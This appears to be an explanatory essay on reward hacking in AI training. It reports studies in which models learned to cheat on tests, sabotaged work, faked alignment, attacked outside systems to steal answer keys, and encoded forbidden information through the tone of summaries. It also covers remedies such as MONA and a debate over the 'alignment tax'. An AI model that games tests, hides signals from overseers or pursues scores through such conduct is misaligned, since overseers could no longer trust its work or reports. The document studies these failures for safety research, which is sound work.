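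When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the rest got better at the arithmetic. The models that hadn't cheated then received preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. Around 1.2% of these solutions were cheats, which remained because the filter kept every solution that passed its test. After this training, several models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one with 7 billion parameters did so on 96% of problems. Others, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, did not learn to cheat.

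Cheating replaced real skill, and some models abandoned correct solutions in order to cheat. Preventing the cheating would therefore have made them better at the task as well as more honest. In the experiment, a few of an older model's cheats were also enough to start a newer model cheating, which suggests how one generation could pass the problem to the next.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat could lead to much wider misbehaviour. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the researchers taught a model about possible cheats and then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned.

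Three remedies worked, each with a different sort of cost:

- **Preventing the cheating** takes labour, because developers have to find exploitable tasks and repair them, or drop them and lose whatever useful practice they offered. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to do this, and says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.
- **More varied safety training** takes further training, and can weaken other skills or cause wrongful refusals if developers do it badly.
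- **Inoculation prompting** changes the training prompts so that they explicitly permit the cheating, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes as cutting its link to behaviour after release. New wording costs little, but the model can still cheat during training, so it may learn less about the actual task.

Later studies disagree about how far the misbehaviour spreads. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, a 2026 reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute produced cheating consistently but wider misbehaviour only sometimes. In their own study, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on a varied set of exploitable tasks, without teaching them the cheats first. Both models learned to cheat often but showed almost no other misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that teaching a model about cheating beforehand may lead it to associate cheating with a malicious character,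 though they say their own training may have been too weak.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, describes a model the size of Opus that was trained on 80 exploitable tasks from Anthropic's real training. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, which it never did before this training. It behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, so its harmful behavior seems to have come from pursuing high scores rather than from a general wish to do damage.

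### Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

Developers can repair a reward only after they notice that a model is exploiting it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require them to notice. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to prepare a cheat several steps ahead. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the action leads to.

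Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, but the program then earns 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1.0 against the easy ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.9 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy.

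Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and earned more measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, although both agents received the same feedback. The researchers had first told the model to program badly, to leave room for improvement, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

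In another experiment, an agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent was less accurate, but it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

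MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version, a fixed copy of the model finished each loan decision, and the outcome determined how much approval the summary received. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. MONA also does not prevent cheats that take a single step, such as flattering a user.

MONA mainly sacrifices good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Winning at Go is a perfectly specified goal, so the restriction would reduce performance without preventing any cheating. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.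 They intend it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

### Is zero the floor?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post, argues that some safety techniques make AI systems more capable. Its main example is RLHF, the training on human feedback that made GPT-4 both safer and far more useful than its base model. Leading companies all adopted it, probably to stay competitive rather than out of fear of a catastrophe. The post accepts that trade-offs remain but argues that the right technique can improve the whole range of them.

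One commenter replied that the tax can't fall below zero. Raters usually reward a model's answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If a developer told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and it would refuse less. On this view, the gain comes from the helpfulness training, which a developer could keep without the restriction. The reply was that RLHF inherently improves safety and capability together, and that refusals explain little of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model.

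Much of the dispute depends on what "capability" means. If it means the best possible score on a fixed measure, a restriction can't increase it, because every option allowed under the restriction is also available without it. If it includes the ability to carry out harmful requests, every successful refusal counts as a loss. But if it means how well a system does what people want, a restriction can increase it. In the example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, a limit of 5 raises the true reward from 0 to 2.5 for a developer who would otherwise have gone to 10.

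A sensible developer who knew where quality peaks would stop at 5 even without a safety requirement. In practice, developers see the stand-in for quality, which may still be rising when true quality begins to fall. A safety requirement can therefore improve on the system developers would actually build, though not on the best unrestricted system anyone could build.

Whichever definition is used, developers may be able to separate the helpful part of a technique from the restriction. With RLHF they probably can, at least in part, so it is a weak example of a negative tax. MONA's programming experiment is a better example because the restriction itself produced the gain. The agent cheated and wrote worse programs when it had the same feedback without the restriction.

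Another commenter objected that a technique can improve capability and still be a tax if spending the same money elsewhere would have improved it more. If a safety method adds two points to a test score and an equally expensive method adds three, choosing the safety method leaves the score one point lower than it could have been. According to the post, however, some alignment techniques may turn out to be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities.

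Competition would lead developers to adopt such techniques only if they could see the benefit. Companies had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF because users noticed the improvement. MONA lowered the measured reward even when it improved the programs, so a company that judged MONA by that reward would reject it.
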